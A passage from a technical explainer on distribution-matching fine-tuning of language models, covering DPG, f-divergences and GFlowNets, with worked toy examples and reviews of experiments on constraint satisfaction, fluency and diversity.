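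This is the REINFORCE formula with DPG's pseudo-reward, p(y)/πθ(y), in place of the reward. The ratio is above 1 when the model produces an output too rarely and below 1 when it does so too often.

The average pseudo-reward is Σ πθ(y) × p(y)/πθ(y) = Σ p(y) = 1, so 1 is a natural baseline. As in REINFORCE, subtracting the baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. It also gives wrong outputs a signal of −1 instead of 0, so they contribute to the update.

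### The restoring force in the toy example

Suppose training has already made the toy model too narrow, so that it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The target is the filtered base model, and REINFORCE uses the average reward, 0.95, as its baseline.

| Answer | Model | Target | DPG signal, p/πθ − 1 | REINFORCE signal, r − 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
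| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | +1.67 | +0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | −1.00 | −0.95 |

Both methods discourage the wrong answer. REINFORCE gives A and B the same signal because both are correct, while DPG discourages A because the model produces it too often.

With one adjustable logit per answer, the average change in each logit is the signal times the answer's probability. For DPG the changes are −0.20, +0.25 and −0.05, which equal the target probabilities minus the model's. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives this difference as the general gradient of forward KL for a softmax. For REINFORCE the changes are +0.040, +0.008 and −0.048, so A's probability keeps growing relative to B's, whereas DPG moves probability from A back to B.

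At the start of training, the model is still the base model, so the pseudo-reward is 1/Z for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The DPG signals are then 1 for each of the two correct outputs and −1 for the wrong one. The REINFORCE signals are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same direction and half the size. The methods differ in direction only once the model's odds among correct answers have shifted from the base model's, because only DPG has a term that depends on this shift.

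### Why this isn't reward maximization

DPG looks like REINFORCE with an unusual reward, but it does not maximize the average of that reward. The average is always 1, so, as with the inverse probability scaling of Sinha and colleagues, training cannot increase it.

Korbak and colleagues make the point through the gradient. When a reward R_θ depends on the model's parameters, the gradient of its average has two terms:

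∇ average(R_θ) = average(∇R_θ) + average(R_θ ∇log πθ)

For an ordinary reward the first term is zero, because the reward doesn't depend on θ. Korbak and colleagues note that it isn't zero for DPG's pseudo-reward, but DPG uses only the second term. The gradient of p/πθ is −(p/πθ) ∇log πθ, so the first term is the second with its sign reversed. In the toy example, the second term changes the logits by −0.20, +0.25 and −0.05, and the first would change them by +0.20, −0.25 and +0.05. Because the two terms cancel, maximizing the average pseudo-reward with the full gradient would, on average, not train the model at all.

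A KL-penalized reward also depends on θ because it contains −β log πθ(y). But in this case the first term of the gradient is −β times the average of ∇log πθ, which is always zero. Penalized training is therefore both reward maximization and distribution matching, while DPG is only distribution matching.

### Estimating the normalizing constant

DPG needs p(y), but developers usually know only the score P(y). The same importance-sampling trick gives the missing constant:

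Z = average over samples y from πθ of [ P(y) / πθ(y) ]

For the narrow toy model, the three ratios are 0.3/0.80 = 0.375, 0.2/0.15 = 1.33 and 0. Their average, weighted by 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, is 0.5, which is the correct value even though the model is far from the base model. For a yes/no constraint, Z is the fraction of the base model's outputs that are acceptable.

When there is only one target, an error in Z matters little. Khalifa and colleagues leave Z out and use P(y) in place of p(y), which only rescales the gradient, as changing the learning rate would. The baseline still requires Z, because it equals Z instead of 1 when the scores are unnormalized. REINFORCE's baseline changes whenever the model does, but Z stays the same throughout training, so a program can average its estimates of Z over all earlier batches, as Korbak and colleagues point out.

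### Sampling from an older copy

The samples can come from a model other than the one being trained. Khalifa and colleagues draw them from a proposal model q and weight each sample y by P(y)/q(y). At first, q is the base model. They periodically estimate whether the trained model has a smaller forward KL from the target than q does, and if so, replace q with a copy of the trained model.

In the toy example, the base model's forward KL from the target is 0.69. The narrow model's is 0.22, so it would replace the base model as the proposal. A collapsed model with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would not replace the base model, because its forward KL is 1.18. The test therefore prevents the program from sampling from a model that has nearly stopped producing B, but it requires holding a second model in memory.

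The baseline needs a correction too. Korbak and colleagues show that it becomes Z πθ(y)/q(y), and after division by Z the whole signal is

( p(y) − πθ(y) ) / q(y)

The numerator determines whether an output becomes more or less likely, while the proposal affects only how often the output is sampled and how much weight it gets.

### A separate target for every prompt

Khalifa and colleagues worked with models that generate text without a prompt. In translation or question answering, each prompt x has its own target, such as π0(y | x) b(y, x), and its own normalizing constant Z_x. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2022) extends DPG to this case by minimizing the forward KL divergence averaged over prompts.

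Z_x differs from prompt to prompt, so it can no longer be absorbed into the learning rate. Suppose the base model is right half the time on one prompt and once in a hundred attempts on another. With one shared constant, the first prompt has fifty times as much weight in the gradient as the second. A model flexible enough to match both targets would still reach them eventually, but a real model has limited capacity and training time, so it would favor the already-easy prompts. Dividing each prompt's gradient by its own Z_x makes the weights equal.

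The program estimates Z_x from a batch of M outputs for that prompt, which affects the update when M is small. If no output is acceptable, the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If exactly one is acceptable, its estimated pseudo-reward is M, however rare that output is. No pseudo-reward can exceed M. This cap keeps the updates moderate but understates how much a very rare output should gain.

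A small batch can also fail to show that a model is narrow. If four samples from the narrow toy model are all A, the estimate of Z is 0.375, the pseudo-reward of A becomes 1, and the signal is 0 instead of −0.25. This would happen in 41% of four-sample batches from that model. Even so, Kruszewski and colleagues found no clear advantage in computing Z before training from 128 base-model samples instead of estimating it from four samples during training.

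Kulkarni and colleagues use the same pseudo-reward for categories of output. They sample a group of answers to one prompt and count how often each language appears. They then add a term to each answer's correctness reward, equal to the desired share of its language divided by the observed share, minus 1. If the target is an even split and a group of 16 contains 12 Spanish and 4 French answers, the term is −0.33 for each Spanish answer and +1 for each French one. This controls the proportions but not the variety within a language, so the Spanish answers could all be identical. Khalifa and colleagues' target also includes the base model's distribution over the answers within each language.

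### Other divergences

Forward KL is one way among many to measure how far a model is from its target. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, generalize DPG to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(πθ || p) = Σ p(y) f( πθ(y) / p(y) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Outputs with p(y) = 0 need a separate term, which is infinite for some choices of f. Taking f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL.

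Differentiating p × f(πθ/p) gives f′(πθ/p) ∇πθ, and ∇πθ equals πθ ∇log πθ. Hence

∇D_f(πθ || p) = average over samples y from πθ of [ f′( πθ(y) / p(y) ) ∇log πθ(y) ]

The pseudo-reward is therefore −f′(πθ/p), and developers can change the divergence by changing this one function.

The table applies four divergences to the narrow toy model, after subtracting each pseudo-reward's average. In the table, u is p/πθ. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Reverse KL is infinite for a target that gives C zero probability, so its row uses the target implied by the KL penalty at β = 0.1, which gives C almost zero probability.

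| Divergence | Pseudo-reward | Signal for A | Signal for B | Signal for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u | −0.25 | +1.67 | −1.00 |
| Reverse KL | log u | +0.15 | +1.41 | −6.57 |
| Total variation | +0.5 if u > 1, −0.5 if u < 1 | −0.15 | +0.85 | −0.15 |
| Jensen–Shannon | log(1 + u) − log 2 | −0.08 | +0.66 | −0.64 |

All four divergences favor B over A, so forward KL isn't the only one with a restoring force. Reverse KL penalizes C so strongly that A also ends up above average, although B gains faster.

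### One optimum, if the model can reach it

A divergence of this kind is zero when the model equals the target, and the usual choices are positive otherwise. Go and colleagues stress that these divergences therefore all have the same optimum if the model can represent the target. In the toy example, a softmax with one logit per answer can represent any target that gives every answer nonzero probability, so minimizing either forward or reverse KL leads to that target.

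Forward and reverse KL have different optima only when the model can't match the target. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) illustrates the contrast with the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two equal peaks. If the peaks are at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, the curve with the lowest forward KL is centered at 0 and has a standard deviation of 3.2. It covers both peaks but is highest in the valley between them, where the target has almost no probability. The curve with the lowest reverse KL covers one peak and misses the other. This is why researchers call forward KL mass-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

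*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, calculates that if a target consists of separate components and the model can reproduce only one of them, its reverse KL is minus the logarithm of that component's share. A toy model limited to one method of proof would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.6) = 0.51 with A and log(1/0.4) = 0.92 with B, so it would choose A. Dropping a method that makes up 1% of the target, while keeping the rest in proportion, gives a reverse KL of only 0.01. Forward KL is infinite if the model drops any method completely.

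Forward KL, in turn, penalizes wrong answers only lightly. If a model gives correct answers in the right proportions but is wrong 10% of the time, its forward KL from the filtered base model is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, while its reverse KL is infinite.

Kruszewski and colleagues show that the choice of divergence can reverse the ranking of two models. In their example, the target gives two correct answers equal probability. The first model is almost uniform over three answers, so it covers both correct ones but is wrong 34% of the time. The second gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, and is wrong only 10% of the time. The first model is closer to the target under forward KL, at 0.42 against 0.57. Under a divergence very close to reverse KL, the second is closer, at 10 against 34. Near reverse KL, the ranking depends almost entirely on the total probability of correct answers,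 so the objective approaches plain reward maximization.

### Differences on the way to the optimum

Two divergences with the same optimum can move a model toward it at very different speeds. Suppose the toy model no longer produces C, and B has fallen to 0.001 against a target of 0.4. Under forward KL, the logit of B rises at a rate of 0.4 − 0.001 = 0.399. Under reverse KL, the signal for B is large, about 6.5, but multiplying it by B's probability gives a rate of only 0.0065. Exact gradient descent therefore starts to restore B about 60 times as fast on forward KL as on reverse KL.

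Go and colleagues repeated an experiment with a target that the model could represent exactly, to test whether the model's limits explained their results. Entropy fell sharply at first under reverse KL, but the model later recovered and covered the rest of the target. Some apparent mode-seeking can therefore be temporary, and a developer who stops training early would mistake it for a lasting loss of variety. Forward KL still lagged behind the other divergences in this test.

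In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call reverse KL the root cause of collapse in GRPO. Their derivation starts from a reward with an entropy bonus and shrinks the bonus to zero, which leaves a target distribution with all its probability on the highest-reward output. Matching that target with forward KL would also produce a collapsed model, so the collapse in their derivation comes more from the target than from the direction of the divergence.

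### What each direction costs

*An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that forward KL is easy to estimate if you can sample from the target, and reverse KL is easy to estimate if you can evaluate the target. Language-model developers can usually evaluate a target up to its normalizing constant but can't sample from it efficiently. Reverse KL suits this situation, while forward KL can be used but its gradients are noisy.

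When the model gives B a probability of 0.001, the fast recovery under forward KL depends almost entirely on one sample in a thousand, which has a pseudo-reward of 400, while each A has 0.6. Most small batches contain no B and hardly change the model, but the few that contain B change it sharply. The variance of the pseudo-reward is 159 here, compared with 0.52 for the narrow model in the earlier table.

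The same difficulty arises at the start of training when the base model rarely meets the constraint. One of Go and colleagues' tasks required every text to contain a particular word. The base model used "amazing" in about one text in 1,000, so the first such text would have a pseudo-reward of 1,000. For "Wikileaks", which appeared in 8 texts per million, the pseudo-reward would be 125,000. DPG is no better than REINFORCE at finding these texts, since neither can learn from an output that never appears in a batch. For this reason, Kulkarni and colleagues first gave their model supervised training in all five languages.

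Several remedies limit the largest pseudo-rewards. Kruszewski and colleagues cap them, and report that without the cap their method is unstable when the divergence is close to forward KL. Li and colleagues compare the model with its target by squared error within each group of samples, which keeps the coefficients in the gradient between −1 and 1. These limits also weaken the signal that would restore a rare correct output. In addition, the group-level target omits any solution missing from the group, so that method can balance only the solutions that the model still produces.

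Jensen–Shannon divergence is a compromise, with a pseudo-reward that is 5.3 instead of 400 at u = 400 and never falls below −0.69 for a wrong output. Go and colleagues recommend it as a reasonable default. Total variation limits the signal even more, but its pseudo-reward jumps from −0.5 to +0.5 as u passes 1, which makes training noisy once the model is close to its target.

Reverse KL has the opposite weakness. Its largest signals come from outputs that the target almost rules out, so a model quickly learns to avoid errors but may also stop producing some correct outputs. Developers also have to soften a yes/no target before using it.

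### Generative flow networks

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, reach a similar method from a different starting point. They build an object step by step and aim to produce each finished object with a probability proportional to its reward. *Trajectory balance* (2022), the paper that introduced their best-known training objective, treats Z as another quantity for the network to learn. For text, which has only one possible order of construction, the loss for a sampled output is

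( log Z + log πθ(y) − log P(y) )²

This is zero for every output exactly when πθ(y) = P(y)/Z. *GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the score π0(y) e^(r(y)/β), so its target distribution is the one implied by a KL penalty.

When the samples come from the current model, the gradient of the squared loss is, on average, twice the gradient of reverse KL. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) discusses this equivalence, and *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (2023) proves a corresponding result for the objective. GFlowNet training of this kind is therefore distribution matching with reverse KL, and it doesn't automatically cover every mode. This fits the earlier experiment in which FlowRL, a GFlowNet method, settled on one of four peaks. A practical advantage of the squared loss is that it is still zero when the model matches the target, even if the samples come from another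 source, such as an older model or a stored dataset.

Liu and colleagues found that the learned Z contributed almost nothing. FlowRL computes log Z with a small neural network, and when they replaced the network's output with random noise, average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the network. This is because, with samples from the current model, log Z multiplies the average of ∇log πθ, which is zero, so it acts only as a baseline. A bad baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged but can make individual updates very large. In one FlowRL run, the gradient norm exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps.

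The replacement estimates log Z as the average of r/β + log π0 − log πθ over the group of sampled answers. Apart from a factor of β, this is the average KL-penalized reward that a group-based policy gradient already subtracts. The method also divides each answer's log-probability ratio by its length to keep long answers from dominating, but the target distribution is exact only without this step.

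## Experiments on controlled text: fluency and diversity

The claim that distribution matching protects fluency and variety comes from three sets of experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, on models that are very small by current standards. Most runs started from GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, and produced texts of at most 40 tokens. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters.

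### Seventeen constraints and four training methods

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on 17 yes/no constraints. Nine required a particular word, ranging from "US", which the base model used in 7 texts per 1,000, to "Wikileaks", which it almost never used. Four required at least one word from a list on a topic such as politics or computers. The other four required a classifier to label the text as positive, very positive, very negative or clickbait.

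For each constraint, the experiments compared distribution matching by DPG with three kinds of reward maximization. Two used REINFORCE, one with a reward of 1 for every acceptable text and the other with the target's score, π0(y) b(y), as the reward. The third, a method by Ziegler and colleagues (2019), combines PPO with a KL penalty.

Training on the target's score is a useful control because it gives REINFORCE the same information that DPG has. In the toy example, the scores are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. The filtered base model has an average score of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26, while a model that always answers A has an average of 0.30. Maximizing the average score therefore favors always answering A, even though the target includes both A and B.

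These results are averages over all 17 constraints. With the plain 0/1 reward, REINFORCE reached its highest satisfaction rate very early, but the model moved extremely far from the base model. Its texts repeated words (low Distinct-1) and resembled one another (high Self-BLEU). Using the target's score as the reward gave the highest Self-BLEU. The penalized method satisfied the constraints slightly more often than distribution matching, but its texts were less varied and its training curves more erratic. Distribution matching stayed closest to the base model and had the best diversity scores.

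### What the models wrote

The printed samples show the differences more clearly than the averages. When the constraint was a "very positive" label, REINFORCE with the 0/1 reward wrote texts such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Each printed text appeared only once in 10,000 samples, so the model's writing had degenerated even though it was not repeating whole texts.

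By contrast, all 10,000 samples from the model trained on the target's score were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" The sentence is fluent, and the classifier accepts it. The base model probably gives it an unusually high probability because it looks like a standard line from a news website.

In 10,000 samples, the penalized model produced one sentence of newspaper self-promotion 4,418 times and another piece of self-promotion 3,560 times. Two random outputs from this model would therefore be identical at least 32% of the time (0.4418² + 0.3560² ≈ 0.32). The printed samples from distribution matching each appeared once and included an ordinary book review.

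This was one of the penalized method's worse cases. Khalifa and colleagues report that the method lost variety across samples in 5 of the 17 experiments, so the penalty prevented the most obvious collapse in the other 12.

The penalized method failed differently on "Wikileaks". None of its eight printed samples contained the word, nor did any of those from training on the target's score, while all eight from distribution matching did. The amount of data may partly explain this, since distribution matching used 2,048 texts per update and the penalized method used 256. Khalifa and colleagues put the word's frequency at 8 in 100,000, so a batch of 2,048 base-model texts has a 15% chance of containing it and a batch of 256 has a 2% chance. Go and colleagues put the frequency ten times lower, which would make both chances smaller but leave their ratio about the same.

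To test fluency, Khalifa and colleagues also compared distribution matching with two methods that steer a model as it generates text. PPLM adjusts the network's internal activations at each step, and CTRL is a 1.6-billion-parameter model that responds to control codes such as a review rating. Each method generated 100 continuations for each of five short openings.

| Method | Positive texts | Perplexity | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
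|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 56% | 13.5 | 0.95 |
| PPLM | 52% | 29.3 | 0.92 |
| CTRL, same sampling settings | 28% | 76.5 | 0.90 |
| CTRL, recommended settings | 78% | 26.8 | 0.97 |

Distribution matching produced by far the most predictable texts, as measured by perplexity, and its printed examples read more naturally. But the perplexity was computed with a GPT-2 small model, which favors a method designed to stay close to GPT-2 small. Its texts were also slightly more alike than those from PPLM, so its advantage here was in fluency, not variety.

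### Why satisfaction stayed below 100%

Models trained with distribution matching still produced many texts that broke the constraint, even though the target distribution gives such texts zero probability. The share of texts that met the constraint was still rising when training stopped, so longer runs would have helped somewhat.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether ordinary supervised learning could do better. They sampled a million texts from GPT-2 small, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing", which are samples from the target distribution. They trained on about 4,100 of these and used the other 500 to detect overfitting. When the model predicted the held-out texts best, only 56% of its own outputs contained the word. Further training raised that share but made the predictions worse, a sign that the model was memorizing its examples.

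The result suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to DPG. A model that writes one token at a time has to work the word in before the text ends, without changing much else. Khalifa and colleagues give the extreme example of a constraint that accepts about half of all sentences based on a hash, a scrambled number computed from the text. A program can check this constraint instantly, but it would be very hard for a language model to learn. However, 4,100 short texts are few, and a larger collection might have allowed more training before overfitting.

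A developer can remove the remaining errors by checking each output and drawing again when it fails. A model that satisfies the constraint 60% of the time needs an average of 1.7 draws per acceptable text. If the base model satisfies the constraint 6% of the time, filtering its outputs would take about 17. Distribution matching therefore reduces the number of draws that filtering needs, and its value depends on whether the acceptable texts keep their relative probabilities from the base model.

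### Biographies in requested proportions

Khalifa and colleagues also tried to set proportions, starting from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. They counted a text as about a woman if enough of its personal pronouns were female. By this measure, 7.4% of the model's biographies were about women, although women account for about 19% of the biographies on English Wikipedia.

| Requirement | Requested | Before | After |
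|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 7.4% | 36.7% |
| Four professions at once: art | 40% | 10.9% | 31.6% |
| science | 40% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| business and politics | 10% | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| sports | 10% | 19.5% | 11.9% |
| Science only, half women: science | 100% | 1.2% | 74.7% |
| women | 50% | 7.4% | 28.8% |

Every proportion moved toward its target, and the one that was already close stayed close. But the proportion in the gender experiment was still more than 13 percentage points short of an even split.

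Some of that shortfall may come from the target itself. The search for the feature weights λ stops once the squared error is below 0.01. If it starts at λ = 0, it approaches 50% from below and stops soon after it passes 40%. The trained model would then have missed its actual target by only three or four points. In the four-profession experiment, however, science biographies were 20 points too low. Stopping the search early can explain at most 10 of those points, so training must have missed the target by at least 10.

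There is no reward-maximization result to compare with these numbers, although training with a KL-penalized reward that defines the same target would have provided one.

### Ten tasks and the effect of a baseline

In their comparison of reward maximization and distribution matching, Korbak and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten tasks, again with GPT-2 small. Six tasks had yes/no constraints, and four had constraints on proportions. The main change was adding the baseline to DPG. This time all methods used the same batch size, 512. The table shows each method's final results, averaged over the six yes/no tasks.

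| Method | Constraint satisfied | KL from base model | Distinct-1 | Self-BLEU-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7% | 0 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 79.6 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 91% | 5.9 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| DPG without baseline | 60% | 3.7 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DPG with baseline | 60% | 3.2 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

REINFORCE again led to degenerate text. A model trained with it to mention "WikiLeaks" did so and then kept repeating "committee chair", and one such text appeared 570 times in 10,000 samples. That repetition earns no reward, so the reward doesn't explain the choice of phrase.

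The penalized method did much better than in the "very positive" experiment. Its texts repeated themselves no more than the base model's, and its printed samples for "amazing" were fluent and all different. It also reached 68% on "WikiLeaks", a word that was missing from all its printed samples in the earlier paper. This suggests that the earlier failure came more from the settings than from the KL penalty. However, Korbak and colleagues describe the method's training as very unstable.

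Adding the baseline to DPG left average satisfaction unchanged on these six tasks, but the model ended closer to both the base model and the target. Across all ten tasks, satisfaction improved on seven, the divergence from the base model fell on all ten, and the estimated forward KL from the target fell on nine.

The baseline made the most difference with small batches. On the "amazing" task, DPG with batches of 256 reached 50% satisfaction after about 1 million samples with the baseline, and never reached it without the baseline. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, DPG needed about 4 million samples. The smaller batches needed fewer samples because they allow more updates per sample. DPG reached 50% after about 3,900 updates with the small batches and 2,000 with the large ones.

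The individual numbers deserve some caution. Korbak and colleagues give no error bars for the main comparison, though they say differences between random seeds were negligible. They also report at least one impossible estimate, a forward KL of 0.00 for the penalized model on "WikiLeaks". A model that includes the word in only 68% of its texts must have a forward KL of at least −log 0.68 = 0.39. Estimating forward KL requires importance sampling, which is unreliable when the samples cover the target poorly.

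### Was the penalized method well tuned?

In both papers, the penalized method adjusts β during training to keep the divergence from the base model near 6.0 for every task, although the tasks require very different amounts of change. For a yes/no constraint, the optimum for any positive β has a divergence of at most log(1/c), where c is the rate at which the base model satisfies the constraint. This limit is the divergence of the filtered base model.

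The next table puts this divergence beside the final results from Korbak and colleagues.

| Constraint | Divergence of filtered base model | KL penalty: satisfied | KL penalty: divergence | DPG with baseline: satisfied | DPG with baseline: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 6.02 | 82% | 5.88 | 69% | 4.74 |
| "WikiLeaks" | 8.54 | 68% | 6.03 | 77% | 7.53 |
| Science words | 2.79 | 100% | 5.88 | 54% | 2.11 |
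| Politics words | 2.65 | 100% | 5.92 | 49% | 1.35 |
| Positive sentiment | 2.06 | 98% | 5.98 | 60% | 1.88 |
| Negative sentiment | 2.14 | 95% | 6.00 | 51% | 1.63 |

On the last four tasks, the penalized model could have met the constraint every time with a divergence below 3. Its controller had a target of 6, so it would have kept lowering β until the model had drifted that far. For the science words, 2.79 of the final divergence of 5.88 came from removing unacceptable texts. The other 3.09 came from changing the relative probabilities of acceptable ones, which earned no extra reward. The toy equivalent would be to allow a divergence of 1.20, exactly enough for the model to answer A every time, when removing C takes only 0.69.

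For "WikiLeaks" the same setting was too strict. The smallest divergence that allows a satisfaction rate of s is

s log(s/c) + (1 − s) log((1 − s)/(1 − c))

With log(1/c) = 8.54, a divergence of 6.03 allows a constraint satisfaction rate of at most about 77%. DPG reached 77% with a divergence of 7.53. This is the only task on which distribution matching satisfied the constraint more often, and the only one on which the penalized method clearly had too little room to change.

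These comparisons therefore show little about what a well-chosen KL penalty can do. A fairer test would try many values of β and compare the methods at equal constraint satisfaction. Unequal satisfaction also affects the small difference in Self-BLEU, 0.91 against 0.88. If 40% of a model's texts don't meet the constraint, they can be about anything, which makes the whole set look more varied. Khalifa and colleagues avoided this problem in one analysis by keeping only texts that met the constraint, 4,000 per task and method. Distribution matching still used the widest vocabulary, which is better evidence of variety, although the penalized method's fixed setting affects that result too.

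The penalized method and DPG also differ in target (softened by β or strict), divergence (reverse or forward KL) and optimizer (PPO or a plain policy gradient) all at once. Only the comparison between DPG and REINFORCE on the target's score holds the score and the basic optimizer fixed. It shows that maximizing a score and matching the distribution it defines lead to very different models.

### The same target with four divergences

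Go and colleagues separated these factors better. They approximated each target with the same policy-gradient method and changed only the pseudo-reward, depending on whether they were minimizing forward KL, reverse KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. Their thirteen tasks covered strict constraints, softened constraints and required proportions. They tuned the training settings once, using forward KL, to give that older method an initial advantage.

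One task was to write positive text. The reward was log φ(y), where φ(y) is the probability that a classifier gave to the positive label, and β was 0.1. The target was therefore proportional to π0(y) φ(y)¹⁰, so a text with φ = 0.9 got about a third of the weight of a text with φ = 1 that was equally likely under π0. Minimizing reverse KL to this target is the same as maximizing the reward with a KL penalty, so this task is the cleanest test in the three papers of how penalized training differs from distribution matching with another divergence.

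Go and colleagues found that training with reverse KL produced the most positive and least varied texts. It achieved the lowest reverse KL but failed to reduce the other three divergences. Training with forward KL, total variation or Jensen–Shannon reduced all four, and Jensen–Shannon did best overall. The next table shows text measures for this task and their averages over four tasks that each required a particular word.

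| Divergence minimized | Positive text: entropy | Positive text: Self-BLEU-5 | Positive text: perplexity | Words: satisfied | Words: Self-BLEU-5 | Words: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 159.1 | 0.62 | 58.9 | 45% | 0.66 | 90.6 |
| Total variation | 157.6 | 0.65 | 59.5 | 60% | 0.67 | 80.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 158.0 | 0.64 | 59.7 | 66% | 0.67 | 79.5 |
| Reverse KL | 151.0 | 0.70 | 53.2 | 60% | 0.66 | 79.5 |

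On positive text, entropy was lower under reverse KL, but the difference was smaller than the reported standard deviations of 8 to 10. The difference in Self-BLEU is more convincing because its standard deviations were only 0.01. The lower perplexity is consistent with these differences, since a model that keeps to the most typical part of its target writes more predictable text, and each sentence looks good when read alone.

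Reverse KL again tended to give lower entropy on the word tasks, but here Go and colleagues found no significant difference in the diversity of the sentences. The Self-BLEU scores alone give no reason to prefer one divergence over another.

Forward KL did worst on these tasks even when Go and colleagues measured success by forward KL, which it was minimizing. They suspect the cause is noise in its pseudo-rewards, which are enormous for the first texts that contain a rare word. Larger batches reduced the noise, but forward KL still lagged. Forward KL is usually said to cover every mode, which describes its optimum, and these runs stopped well before reaching it.

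The softened targets include some texts without the word, so higher satisfaction isn't always better. If the researchers kept β = 0.1 from the sentiment task, a word that appears in 1 in 1,000 of the base model's texts would appear in 96% of its target's texts. "Wikileaks", which appears in 8 in a million, would appear in only 15%. The average over the four words would be 65%. Jensen–Shannon's 66% would almost match this average, and a model that always used the word would overshoot it.

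Two further tasks involved proportions. The first required all biographies to be about science and half to be about women. Every other divergence again beat forward KL, and reverse KL came closest to the requirements but seemed to lose some variety. The second task used a classifier that scores how favorably a text describes a group. GPT-2's texts about Muslims scored 0.385 on average, and the goal was 0.568, the score of its texts about Christians. Training raised the average to about 0.455, a little over a third of the way to the goal. Total variation did poorly on this task because the base model started close to the target, where total variation's pseudo-reward is noisiest.

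Across the tasks that Go and colleagues summarize, reverse KL consistently met the requirements most closely but had the least entropy, while forward KL met them least closely and had the most entropy. No other divergence beat Jensen–Shannon on both measures at once.

Go and colleagues repeated the sentiment task with larger versions of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. All four divergences produced more positive text as the models grew, and their ranking stayed roughly the same. The researchers take this as a sign that the findings will extend to still larger models. This is some evidence, but it comes from a single task and one family of models without instruction tuning.

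### Requested proportions in a current model

Recent work has again studied proportions, using models that follow instructions and solve problems. In MaD-RL, Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the category-level pseudo-rewards described earlier. They also compared forward KL with three other measures of distance: reverse KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and half the sum of squared differences between the two sets of proportions. When the target proportions are equal, the squared-difference measure matches the frequency reward in GAPO, an earlier method by Anschel and colleagues (2025).

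Each experiment had five categories and two targets. One target split the outputs evenly among all five categories, and the other gave a third of the outputs to each of three categories and none to the remaining two.

In the simplest experiment, each prompt asked the model to name one member of a set of five, such as the oceans, and any of the five was a correct answer. There were 64 such topics, each with ten prompt wordings. In one version the prompt listed the options, and in the other the model had to recall them. Testing every combination of four distance measures, two targets, two versions and three random seeds took 48 runs of 6,000 steps each.

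The other experiments combined the pseudo-reward with a reward for correct answers. The model solved mathematics problems in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, or wrote contest programs in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. The original model did nearly all its mathematics in English and nearly all its programming in Python, so the researchers first used supervised training to make it use the languages roughly equally. Evaluation prompts didn't ask for a particular language. Training on correctness alone then destroyed the balance in both tasks, and in programming the model largely went back to Python.

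Kulkarni and colleagues report that MaD-RL moved the proportions toward the requested ones, with a trade-off in accuracy. Both KL divergences and Jensen–Shannon came closer to the uneven target than squared differences did. One reason may be the size of the pseudo-rewards. Suppose 1 of 16 answers is in English, which the uneven target excludes. The pseudo-reward for that answer is −0.06 under squared differences, −0.35 under Jensen–Shannon and −1 under forward KL. If correctness has a weight of 0.9 and the pseudo-reward 0.1, a correct English answer earns 0.9 for correctness and loses 0.006 under squared differences, compared with 0.1 under forward KL.

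A strong pseudo-reward can also work against correctness. Suppose the target is an even split, and a group of 16 contains 12 Spanish answers and one Hindi answer. Under forward KL, each Spanish answer gets a pseudo-reward of −0.73 and the Hindi one gets +2.2. The researchers tried correctness weights of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55.

| Correctness weight | Correct Spanish answer | Wrong Hindi answer |
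|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

At the two lower weights, the wrong answer gets a higher reward than the correct one. Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the correctness reward by 1 plus a multiple of the pseudo-reward, so a wrong answer gets no reward in any language. But if the model never answers correctly in a language, it gets no reward for using that language, however rare the language has become.

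## Reasoning models: accuracy on one attempt and coverage over many

On a task with a verifier, researchers can measure lost diversity by counting the problems a model can no longer solve. If a model generates 256 proofs of a theorem and Lean accepts one, the theorem is proved even if the other 255 fail. But if the model has stopped producing the only kind of proof that works, it can no longer prove the theorem.

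Losing B in the toy example doesn't lower pass@k, because A still solves the problem. Pass@k falls when the model also uses A on problems that only B can solve. Suppose A and B are proof methods that both work on a training problem, but only B proves some other theorem. A model that has learned to use A every time will fail every attempt at that theorem.

### How the ranking can reverse

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one in 50% of its attempts and the hard one in 2%. After training, it always solves the easy one but solves the hard one in only 0.01% of its attempts. The table shows the average pass@k over the two problems.

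| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 50% |
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
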